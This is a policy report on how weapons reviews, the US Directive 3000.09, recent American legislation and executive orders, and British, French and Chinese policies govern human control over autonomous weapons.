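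The last step is a decision to approve the munition, approve it with conditions or reject it, perhaps after more tests. Goussac and Liivoja think a finding that a system's normal use is unlawful should override any advice to use it. The ministry can still decline a system found lawful for other reasons.

### Where AI strains the procedure

The munition is a fairly easy case, because tanks look unlike most civilian vehicles and armies can often find places with little traffic. The ICRC (2026) reported in March that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. It also warned that the limits on targets and locations are loosening. Test results from open country or the sea are of little help in judging how a weapon will behave in a city. Its behaviour in an unfamiliar place is also hard to predict if developers trained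 the software on incomplete, biased or artificial data.

Software also changes after approval. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps altering the product to maintain or improve it. Buchan thinks only a material change makes an old weapon "new" under Article 36, so making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia's guide goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole service life.

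Retraining shows why Buchan's test is hard to apply. If engineers retrain the munition's software on new pictures of the same tanks, its purpose stays the same, but it may start to confuse tanks with a type of tractor that it used to ignore. Nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing the software, which is much of the work of a new review. Buchan's test is even harder to apply to a system that keeps learning during operations, because its behaviour can change from one mission to the next.

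The problem grows when many small workshops and front-line units modify weapons themselves. In April 2026 the ICRC brought legal advisers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss reviews under these conditions, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's PILAC programme.

Another difficulty is that developers often cannot explain why a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, reached a particular answer. Without an explanation, Buchan writes, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". That overstates the problem a little, since a large and varied trial is evidence even when nobody can explain the result. But it is evidence only about conditions like those of the trial, and engineers who do not know what the software relies on cannot tell which other conditions are alike.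 Buchan suggests that reviewers impose strict limits, such as purely defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control throughout, and reject the system if those are not enough.

Decision-support systems may escape review. The ICRC does not class such a system as an autonomous weapon when a person makes the decision. Buchan, relying largely on press and human rights reports, describes three that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, Gospel marks buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Analysts check the suggestions, and officers decide whom or what to attack.

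Buchan argues that all three still fall under Article 36, because a "means" of warfare includes equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. On this reading, software that helps to choose targets needs a review, but a navigation aid does not. Buchan would have the reviewer of Where's Daddy? warn commanders about excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of it before each strike. But Article 36 does not bind Israel, and American policy requires reviews only for weapons and weapon systems, which could leave out a tool such as Maven. Goussac and Liivoja would avoid the argument over labels by asking what a system does and whether international law regulates that function.

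### Proposals to adapt reviews

By December 2025 the CCW's expert group had provisionally agreed that states should review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The draft also called for realistic simulations of the weapon in its operational environment. It said that states "should" conduct reviews, but by the last day of talks in September 2026 the paragraph on reviews used "must". A United Nations transcript shows that Turkey, which is not a party to Protocol I, then said for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The change to "must" may therefore make little difference to states that, like Turkey, are outside the protocol.

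Other proposals bring lawyers in earlier. Copeland, in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, divides the review into three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires. Then, before the weapon is used in conflict, they decide whether it is lawful, and they monitor it once it is in service. For the munition, a lawyer at the design stage could ask for a fixed limit on the search area and a record of every attack, which would be harder to add once production has started. According to Australian Defence Magazine, Copeland also promotes a scheme called Lawful by Design, under which purchasing agencies would demand evidence of legal compliance when companies bid.

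The manufacturer often owns the test data needed for a review. Goussac and Liivoja report that contracts and trade secrecy can keep this data from the state, so a ministry that wants a proper review should secure access before it signs the purchase contract.

Australia has also convened three expert meetings to spread good practice. The first, in Sydney in 2023, produced 30 elements of possible good practice, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. Experts from eight states attended the second, as Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. At the third, in Geneva in 2025, government experts shared their own procedures, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). These efforts are voluntary. They mostly help states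 that already want to do reviews, and are unlikely to lead governments that have never reviewed even simple weapons to review every software update.

### Could better reviews stand in for a treaty?

One argument for relying on reviews is that national reviewers can read the code and secret test results that a state would hide from a foreign inspector. They can also start now and tailor conditions to each weapon. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider reviews, "done properly", a critical way to keep inherently unlawful weapons out of use and to restrict others, though they concede that few states have much practice and that no standard method exists. Russia also prefers to leave decisions to national governments, and told CCW members in September 2026 that states should choose their own forms of human control, according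 to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

But the reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and they usually keep their findings secret. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the provision, pointed out that no international body oversees reviews and that states have not agreed on standards for them. Two armies could look at the same error rates for the town road and reach opposite decisions, and neither would have to explain itself. Austria warned the CCW of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Secrecy also limits what a review can do for arms control, because a rival has no reason to match restraint it cannot see.

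More openness would help a little. In 2013, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns called for transparency in legal reviews of robotic weapons, as Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recount in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Goussac and Liivoja think states can build confidence by explaining how they conduct reviews, even if they keep the results secret. Outsiders would still have to trust that a state had followed its procedure in a particular case.

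Even if every state reviewed its weapons honestly, a gap would remain, because reviewers apply the law as it stands. Suppose the army asks for a version of the munition that attacks soldiers instead of tanks. If it can reliably tell soldiers from civilians and from troops who are wounded or surrendering, a reviewer who does not accept the Martens Clause as a separate test has little ground to refuse it. The NGO Article 36 argues that the states considering such weapons should not be the only ones to make these decisions. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature. That would rule out the new version but still allow the one that attacks tanks.

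A government could impose the same limit on its own forces alone. A treaty could bind other states to that limit, but it would still depend on national reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers every rule of international law that binds a state, so any state that had joined both treaties would have to check new weapons against the limit. If the new treaty had no inspectors, the national reviewers might be the only people who examined the software.

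## How does the United States regulate autonomy in its own weapons?

The United States regulates autonomous weapons mainly through Directive 3000.09, a policy the Defense Department wrote for itself in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The directive sets design and testing rules for weapons with autonomous functions but does not ban any. Some of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive, and a Senate committee tried to write the directive's main rules into law. In early December it was still unclear whether either effort had changed the rules.

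### What the directive covers

The current edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to the whole Department and to every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use in combat.

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The directive calls autonomous weapons with such an operator "operator-supervised". In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator must choose the individual targets or the "specific target group" to attack, but software may find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition.

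A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, not a type of target, such as one model of tank. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous when its operator tells it to attack a particular formation of tanks, and autonomous when the operator tells it to attack any tank of a given model.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which on a plain reading exempts decision-support software such as Maven, even when its suggestions determine what a pilot bombs.

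### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". American diplomats have told the UN talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the mission.

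The 2023 directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack before the weapon fires, though many people believe that American policy requires one. A commander can exercise judgement over the use of force before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and the weapon may then find its targets alone. Part of the confusion may come from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

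The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though some people believe it does. Its first edition let senior officials approve lethal, fully autonomous weapons. But that edition also encouraged the belief in a ban, and in 2013 Human Rights Watch described it as in effect a moratorium on such weapons.

Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Engineers can check whether a weapon has these features, but no test can establish whether they allow an "appropriate" level of judgement.

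### Which weapons need senior approval

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment ("materiel")
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, again by targeting only equipment
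- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless they are exempt. Exempt weapons still have to meet the design and testing standards and pass a legal review, and officials must document at both stages why the exemption applies.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
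|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
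| Control of an attack | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or get an operator's input | Operators can understand the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| Risks | The design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
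| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Weapons that use AI must also comply with the AI principles the Department adopted in 2020. One of these is that people must be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

The first approval comes fairly late. A major programme enters formal development at "Milestone B", when the Department commits itself to engineering a product, so a service can do years of research and build early prototypes before then without asking anyone on the list. The second approval is harder to avoid because "fielding" covers any operational use. A service that sends a prototype into combat needs this approval even if it calls the weapon an experiment.

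The three officials approve a type of weapon and have no role in individual attacks. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. This standard is close to the "material" change test that Buchan proposed for legal reviews, and it is just as hard to apply to retrained software.

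### A ship's defence against missiles

The US Navy's Phalanx is an automatic, radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so the crew has little time to decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system detects an incoming object, assesses whether it is a threat and fires without waiting for an order.

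Under the directive, such a gun is autonomous, and it is also operator-supervised because the crew can stop it. It defends a ship with people aboard against sudden attacks, and it fires at equipment. It therefore falls under the second exemption, so the Navy could develop and field a new gun of this kind without the three senior approvals.

The exemption would no longer apply if the Navy reprogrammed the gun to pick out individual swimmers or soldiers, because people are not materiel. It would also no longer apply if the crew could not intervene. If the Navy mounted the gun on an uncrewed vessel, the third exemption would cover it as long as someone could supervise it remotely.

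The third exemption, for defending uncrewed craft, is looser in one respect than the one for crewed ships, because it omits the limit to "time-critical or saturation attacks". Read literally, it might cover armed drones that escort a reconnaissance drone and destroy any radar that could guide a missile towards it. The text does not make clear how far from the protected drone the escorts may attack.

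### A drone swarm and a scattered tank formation

Suppose an operator sees twelve enemy tanks on a road and sends twelve explosive drones after them. The drones divide the tanks among themselves on the way. The swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval because the operator selected the tanks as a specific target group, even though no person decides which drone hits which tank.

Before the drones arrive, the tanks scatter into woods and villages where other tanks of the same model are already hiding. Whether the swarm is semi-autonomous or autonomous now depends on its software. It is semi-autonomous if the drones have followed each of the twelve tanks, because they are still attacking what the operator chose, or if they lose the tanks and then turn back or contact the operator. But if the designers meant the drones to search the area for anything that looks like that model of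 tank, the swarm is an autonomous weapon. None of the exemptions fits, because the swarm is not defending anything. The army needs both rounds of approval even if the search is only a fallback, since a weapon with even one autonomous mode counts as autonomous.

The hard case arises when a tank disappears under trees and a similar one comes out ten minutes later, because the software can only estimate whether it is the same tank. The directive accepts comparable uncertainty for homing missiles that lock on after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if the army's tactics "maximize the probability" that the missile's sensor will detect only the targets an operator selected. The directive gives no figure for that probability. The swarm's classification might depend on how far and for how long the drones may fly after they last detected the formation. The service that wants the weapon makes this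 judgement first. It can ask a working group of officials for advice on whether the swarm needs senior approval, but the directive does not require it to.

If the swarm goes to the three officials, they would need to know the limits of the search area, how long the search would last, what the drones do when they lose contact, and the risk to tractors and ambulances. If they approved a swarm to hunt tanks in open country for twenty minutes, using it later against trucks in a town would probably require a new review, because both the targets and the surroundings would be different. A regional commander could not make that change alone, because the directive forbids commanders to use or modify weapons outside the exemptions without specific approval.

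### How a waiver works

In cases of "urgent military need", any official who takes part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirement for senior approval. The deputy secretary decides alone. The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for a waiver or require the Department to publish it.

A waiver removes the senior review and the list of things the officials must verify, but the rest of the directive still applies. If war broke out and the army wanted the swarm at once, the deputy secretary could excuse it from both rounds of approval. The army would still have to test the swarm, design it to allow appropriate human judgement and use it lawfully. But no one outside the army would have to confirm that it had done so before the drones flew, although the testing office must still approve the test plans of some large programmes.

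### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, amended slightly in 2017), used the same standard of human judgement and the same two rounds of approval, but differed in several details.

| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Military officer who approves | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Could defend only crewed bases and platforms, and could not select people as targets | Can also defend uncrewed craft, and can select only equipment |
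| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not then select new targets | No separate rule |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| AI | No specific rules | Compliance with the Department's AI principles |
| Waiver of senior review | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

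The rule on lost links is important in a war with heavy jamming. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous drones to be designed so that they could not start choosing their own targets if cut off from their operators. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence, but a drone designed to do this would have an autonomous mode, so senior officials would normally have to review and approve it.

A waiver can now remove the requirement that the three officials check that the legal review is complete. The services must still carry out the review whenever they buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, under a separate paragraph of the 2023 edition that the waiver does not cover.

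The newer edition is stricter in other places. It requires reviewers to consider the geographical limits of an attack and the risks to non-targets, explains when a modified weapon needs a fresh review, and requires staff to monitor weapons after fielding. It also replaces "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised", which means much the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

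### Who is left out, and whether the procedure helps

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised the directive since the first edition. It objects that the policy binds only the Defense Department. The CIA, which has carried out many lethal drone strikes, would not have to seek approval under the directive for an autonomous drone. Human Rights Watch also objects that officials can waive the review, and that a policy of self-restraint may not survive once other countries field such weapons.

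The objection that the Department's rules do not cover the CIA is correct. The Department cannot fix this by redrafting them, because the defense secretary does not command the CIA. Only the president or Congress could extend the rules to it.

Defenders of the directive reply that a clear procedure helps good systems get approved. An engineer who believes that autonomous weapons are illegal, or who cannot find out what senior officials expect, may drop a useful design or discover a disqualifying problem after years of work. The 2023 edition is meant to prevent this with a flow chart, a published list of what reviewers will check, a working group to consult and a named office that receives requests. A system that can recognise and avoid civilian vehicles, for example, might then reach soldiers sooner.

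This is a good reason to have a written procedure, but it does not answer Human Rights Watch's objection, because the Department can still use a fast and predictable review to approve weapons that the organisation thinks no state should have. The directive also does not require the Department to publish approvals, refusals or waivers, so the public cannot judge whether the procedure has stopped bad weapons or only sped up the approval of good ones.

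### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires the secretary to review the directive every year. The aim is for the Department to adopt AI deliberately, in systems that leave the chain of command intact. The memorandum does not specify which exemptions or approvals should change. It does not mention the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", either to keep it or to drop it.

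Policy is generally moving towards faster adoption. In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, though he also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person could do after an attack as well as before it. The memorandum also covers relations with AI suppliers, including the termination of some contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for military AI inside the chain of command. That fits the directive, which has always relied on the Department's own officials.

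The memorandum is addressed to the CIA's director, among others, and the agency must follow its general policies on AI. But the memorandum orders only the defense secretary to update rules on autonomous weapons, so the gap that Human Rights Watch identified remains.

The same document rescinded President Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* "and associated guidance". The memorandum had directed agencies to use AI "while protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety". An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. "Associated guidance" appears to include that framework. If so, this written limit on AI and nuclear weapons is no longer in force, although the Pentagon may still follow it in practice.

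The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no clear public sign of a new edition of the directive, and the January 2023 text is the latest one known to be public. The Department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update without announcing it. A 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the notice need not be public. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the new rules on AI may never be published.

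A yearly review can help the directive keep up with software, which changes quickly. The first edition stood for a decade with only administrative amendments. But yearly review also makes the standard easier to loosen gradually, and contractors may have trouble designing a weapon over five years if the rules could change every year. Tan argues that the directive's definitions need updating rather than a complete overhaul.

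### A command for autonomous warfare

The Department also began to build an organisation to use more of these weapons while its rules were due for revision. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct operations in a region or in a field such as cyber or special operations, while the Army, Navy and other services train and equip the forces.

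Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports from a memo dated 30 November that a team called Project Agincourt is setting up the new headquarters. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and build cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers.

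Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind. The project's leaders wrote that without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might let Hegseth assemble much of the organisation from existing offices.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed something similar months earlier. Section 917 of its defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), is titled "Establishment of United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command". The Arms Control Association reports that the committee wants to mandate the command, but the committee's own summary refers to "permitting" it.

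The command would not by itself change which weapons need senior approval. The directive already applies to combatant commands, but mostly as users of weapons. It makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing safe systems and submitting them for review. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If these include buying its own drones, the Department should explicitly give it the same responsibilities. Otherwise the organisation with the strongest interest in fielding autonomous weapons quickly would have less clearly defined duties than the Army or the Navy.

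### Congress tries to turn policy into law

Before 2026, Congress mostly required information about autonomous weapons and left the rules to the Pentagon. Besides the notice of changes, it required regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The defence act for 2025 also made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. The 2026 act created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

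The Senate committee's text of June 2026 went much further. It would codify the directive's review process and its standard of human judgement, and would add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". As the Arms Control Association describes it, the text would require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with adequate monitoring data
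- methods for a person to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The committee also wanted a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could show that several services had met the same fault, which each might otherwise treat as an isolated accident. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work as expected against a capable enemy, but the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

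The text would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. The new wording would go beyond the 2025 statement of policy because it is a prohibition.

The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

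### Rival bills

Several senators had offered their own versions in the days before. The committee relied mainly on a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The draft also included substantial parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's Senate bill, *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), was meant to set requirements for human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons. Kelly wanted to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

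Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a wider nuclear rule that would also have banned the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left out the targeting ban. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own bills. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

The senators were reacting partly to the administration's policies. Hegseth had ordered in January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon then clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were also poor for other reasons. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, points to disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers.

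The House committee's draft directed the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but it gave fewer details and mostly left the Pentagon to write the rules. The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Negotiators therefore had to choose between the House approach and the Senate text, which set rules itself.

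### What survived in December

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise bill. Negotiators based it on the version the committee reported in June and the one the House passed in July. Both chambers still had to pass the compromise, and the president had to sign it.

The Senate committee's announcement does not list which parts of its framework the negotiators kept or dropped, so it is unconfirmed whether the rules on human judgement, the incident repository, the nuclear prohibition and the new command survived. Reed, who co-wrote the framework, released the text with the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, but that does not show that Reed's provisions are in it.

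The bill contains some narrower provisions on autonomy. The U.S. House of Representatives' text includes sections on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels" and on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Another section calls for a plan and report on drone units and autonomous capabilities. A section on regional test hubs, an idea from the House Armed Services Committee's draft, would help the services find places to test new weapons. These sections cover particular equipment and facilities, and they are not evidence that Congress adopted general rules on human judgement.

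### What a statute would add, and what it would leave vague

If Congress enacted the Senate framework, later defense secretaries could not remove it in an annual review. They could still revise the directive, but only within the law. The deputy secretary could waive a statutory requirement only if the statute allowed it, so a waiver clause could matter as much as the safeguards. The incident repository might also give legislators a record of how these weapons behave after approval, which they now lack.

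The requirement for records goes beyond the directive's general call for "auditable" technology, and it may be difficult to meet in full. A drone can store the image from its camera and the score its software gave to a possible tank, but often not the reasons for that score. Congress or the Department would have to decide whether the image and score are enough.

The draft would leave its standard for human involvement open to interpretation. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without defining the phrase precisely, and "ultimate human responsibility" could mean either that a person must be able to stop an attack or only that someone must answer for it afterwards. The draft also requires weapons to comply with Department policy, so the Department could loosen that requirement by changing its own policy.

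This vagueness would matter as soon as an enemy jammed the link between a weapon and its supervisor. If the law requires supervision throughout an attack, it could rule out the swarm that searches the woods for tanks. If a weapon only has to allow supervision while its radio works, almost any drone with a radio could comply.

The nuclear ban is clearer but narrow. It would forbid an AI system from deciding to launch, but not from warning of an incoming attack, selecting targets or recommending a response to a president with a few minutes to decide. Gillibrand's bill would have closed part of that gap by banning the use of AI in nuclear targeting.

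## What rules have other military powers set for themselves?

Most other leading military powers have made some public commitment on AI or autonomous weapons, and nearly all promise human control. But none of the main national policies is a statute, and few rule out a weapon that the country's own forces are likely to want. Britain has published an unusually detailed account of its approval procedure. China and Russia have published principles and definitions but almost nothing about who applies them. The European Union and the Council of Europe have written binding laws on AI that exclude military uses.

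### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person can meet this standard by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry thinks real-time supervision would sometimes be a mistake, for example when a ship has to defend itself against hypersonic missiles.

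The policy also states that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any. But it uses the term for weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, so a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own inside an area chosen by an officer might not count. The American directive would class the same drone as autonomous. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, a briefing by a campaign group, calls the British wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, an early reaction from British campaigners, welcomes the admission that some weapons would be unacceptable but finds the policy short on detail.

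In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The newspaper presented this as a challenge to the principle that people should always choose the targets. Carns insisted that it was consistent with existing policy. Read literally, the policy does allow it, because the 2022 document never required a person to choose each target. Some officials reportedly want to go further and make human involvement optional, which would change the policy.

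There is no clear sign that the government has made that change. On 20 October 2026 a Foreign Office minister repeated the commitment to "safe, legal and ethical" military AI but did not mention a new standard for weapons (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). But the pressure is towards looser rules. In February the Ministry of Defence opened a review of its regulations on uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) describes the goal as an environment "as permissive and simple as possible". Cole and Wilkinson (*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, 2026) put planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI.

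### How a British project gets approval

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned its principles into instructions for staff in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It covers far more than weapons, including software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest plans to commanders, and language models used in personnel work. It excludes public search engines and low-risk office software. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, appears to exempt decision-support tools.

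JSP 936 has no list of banned systems. The ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on what the job is. It accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that developers could find an acceptable way to deliver it. A team must therefore assess the ethical risk of its project, and the risk rating determines who must approve the project.

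- For minor and moderate risks, the approval comes from within the part of the ministry that runs the project, such as the Army.
- Major risks go to a central body, for example the committee that approves investments.
- Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

The rating should reflect residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the Army wants software that proposes artillery targets. The team rates the danger to civilians as severe, then adds a rule that two analysts must check every proposal and lowers the rating to moderate, so the Army can approve the project itself. If the analysts are tired and accept nearly every proposal, the risk is still severe, but no minister has seen the project. The directive singles out AI used in the application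 of force for special attention, but whether a project is referred to the centre still depends on how high the risk is.

Other parts of the directive are stricter. Staff must safely stop developing or using a system if it is causing severe harm. Each major branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

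The directive binds the ministry's staff, but it is not a law that outsiders can readily enforce. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist when it was written. Teams that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the difficulty of putting the directive's requirements into practice. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due about now, but as of early December 2026 the 2024 edition was the latest known to be public.

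Britain publishes more about its oversight procedures than most countries do. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), for instance, include an item on how the Army and the submarine agency were applying the directive. But the panel only advises, and the 2022 policy acknowledged that the panel had no part in writing the section on autonomous weapons. Readers can see who approves a "severe" risk but not how a team decides that a risk is severe, because the toolkit for assessing ethical risk was not public as of 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an ethics tool created with the ministry's research laboratory.

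### The Lords ask for a definition

To settle what Britain's promise means, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. It suggested defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction by an operator.

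In its February 2024 *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the UK government declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons and promised to work with allies on norms and standards for military AI. Its 2022 policy had already warned that states would struggle to agree on technical definitions and that technology could overtake any approach they chose.

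That worry is reasonable for a treaty, but it is a weaker excuse in the case of a national rule, which the government can amend alone. The Lords' definition would also have been awkward for Britain. Carns told the Financial Times that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". Such missiles could count as fully autonomous under the Lords' wording, and Britain could then no longer say that it has no fully autonomous weapons.

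The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government has promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. This promise, like the nuclear ban in the US Senate committee's draft, still allows AI in warning and communications.

### France divides lethal weapons in two

In 2019 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said that the country would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control. The ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body of civilians and officers, defined what this meant in an opinion of April 2021.

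The committee calls a lethal weapon fully autonomous if it can change its own operating rules, especially for attacking targets, beyond the framework set for its use, and can decide to act without military commanders assessing the situation. It advised France to renounce such weapons. It calls a lethal weapon partly autonomous if commanders assess the situation and then hand over tasks such as identifying and attacking targets, within limits of time and space. The committee found these weapons acceptable under certain conditions, including that the weapon cannot change the mission or its rules by itself.

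This line is easier to apply than the British standard, because engineers can check whether software can rewrite its own operating rules. But it also allows weapons that pick their own targets, which count as partly autonomous as long as they follow fixed rules in an area a commander has assessed. The committee also supported continued research on autonomy, partly so that France could defend itself against states or terrorists that used fully autonomous weapons.

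### China and Russia

China told the UN talks in 2018, and again with small changes in 2022, which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. They have five features:

- they are lethal
- no person intervenes or controls them at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they attack indiscriminately
- they learn from their surroundings in ways that can take them beyond what people expected

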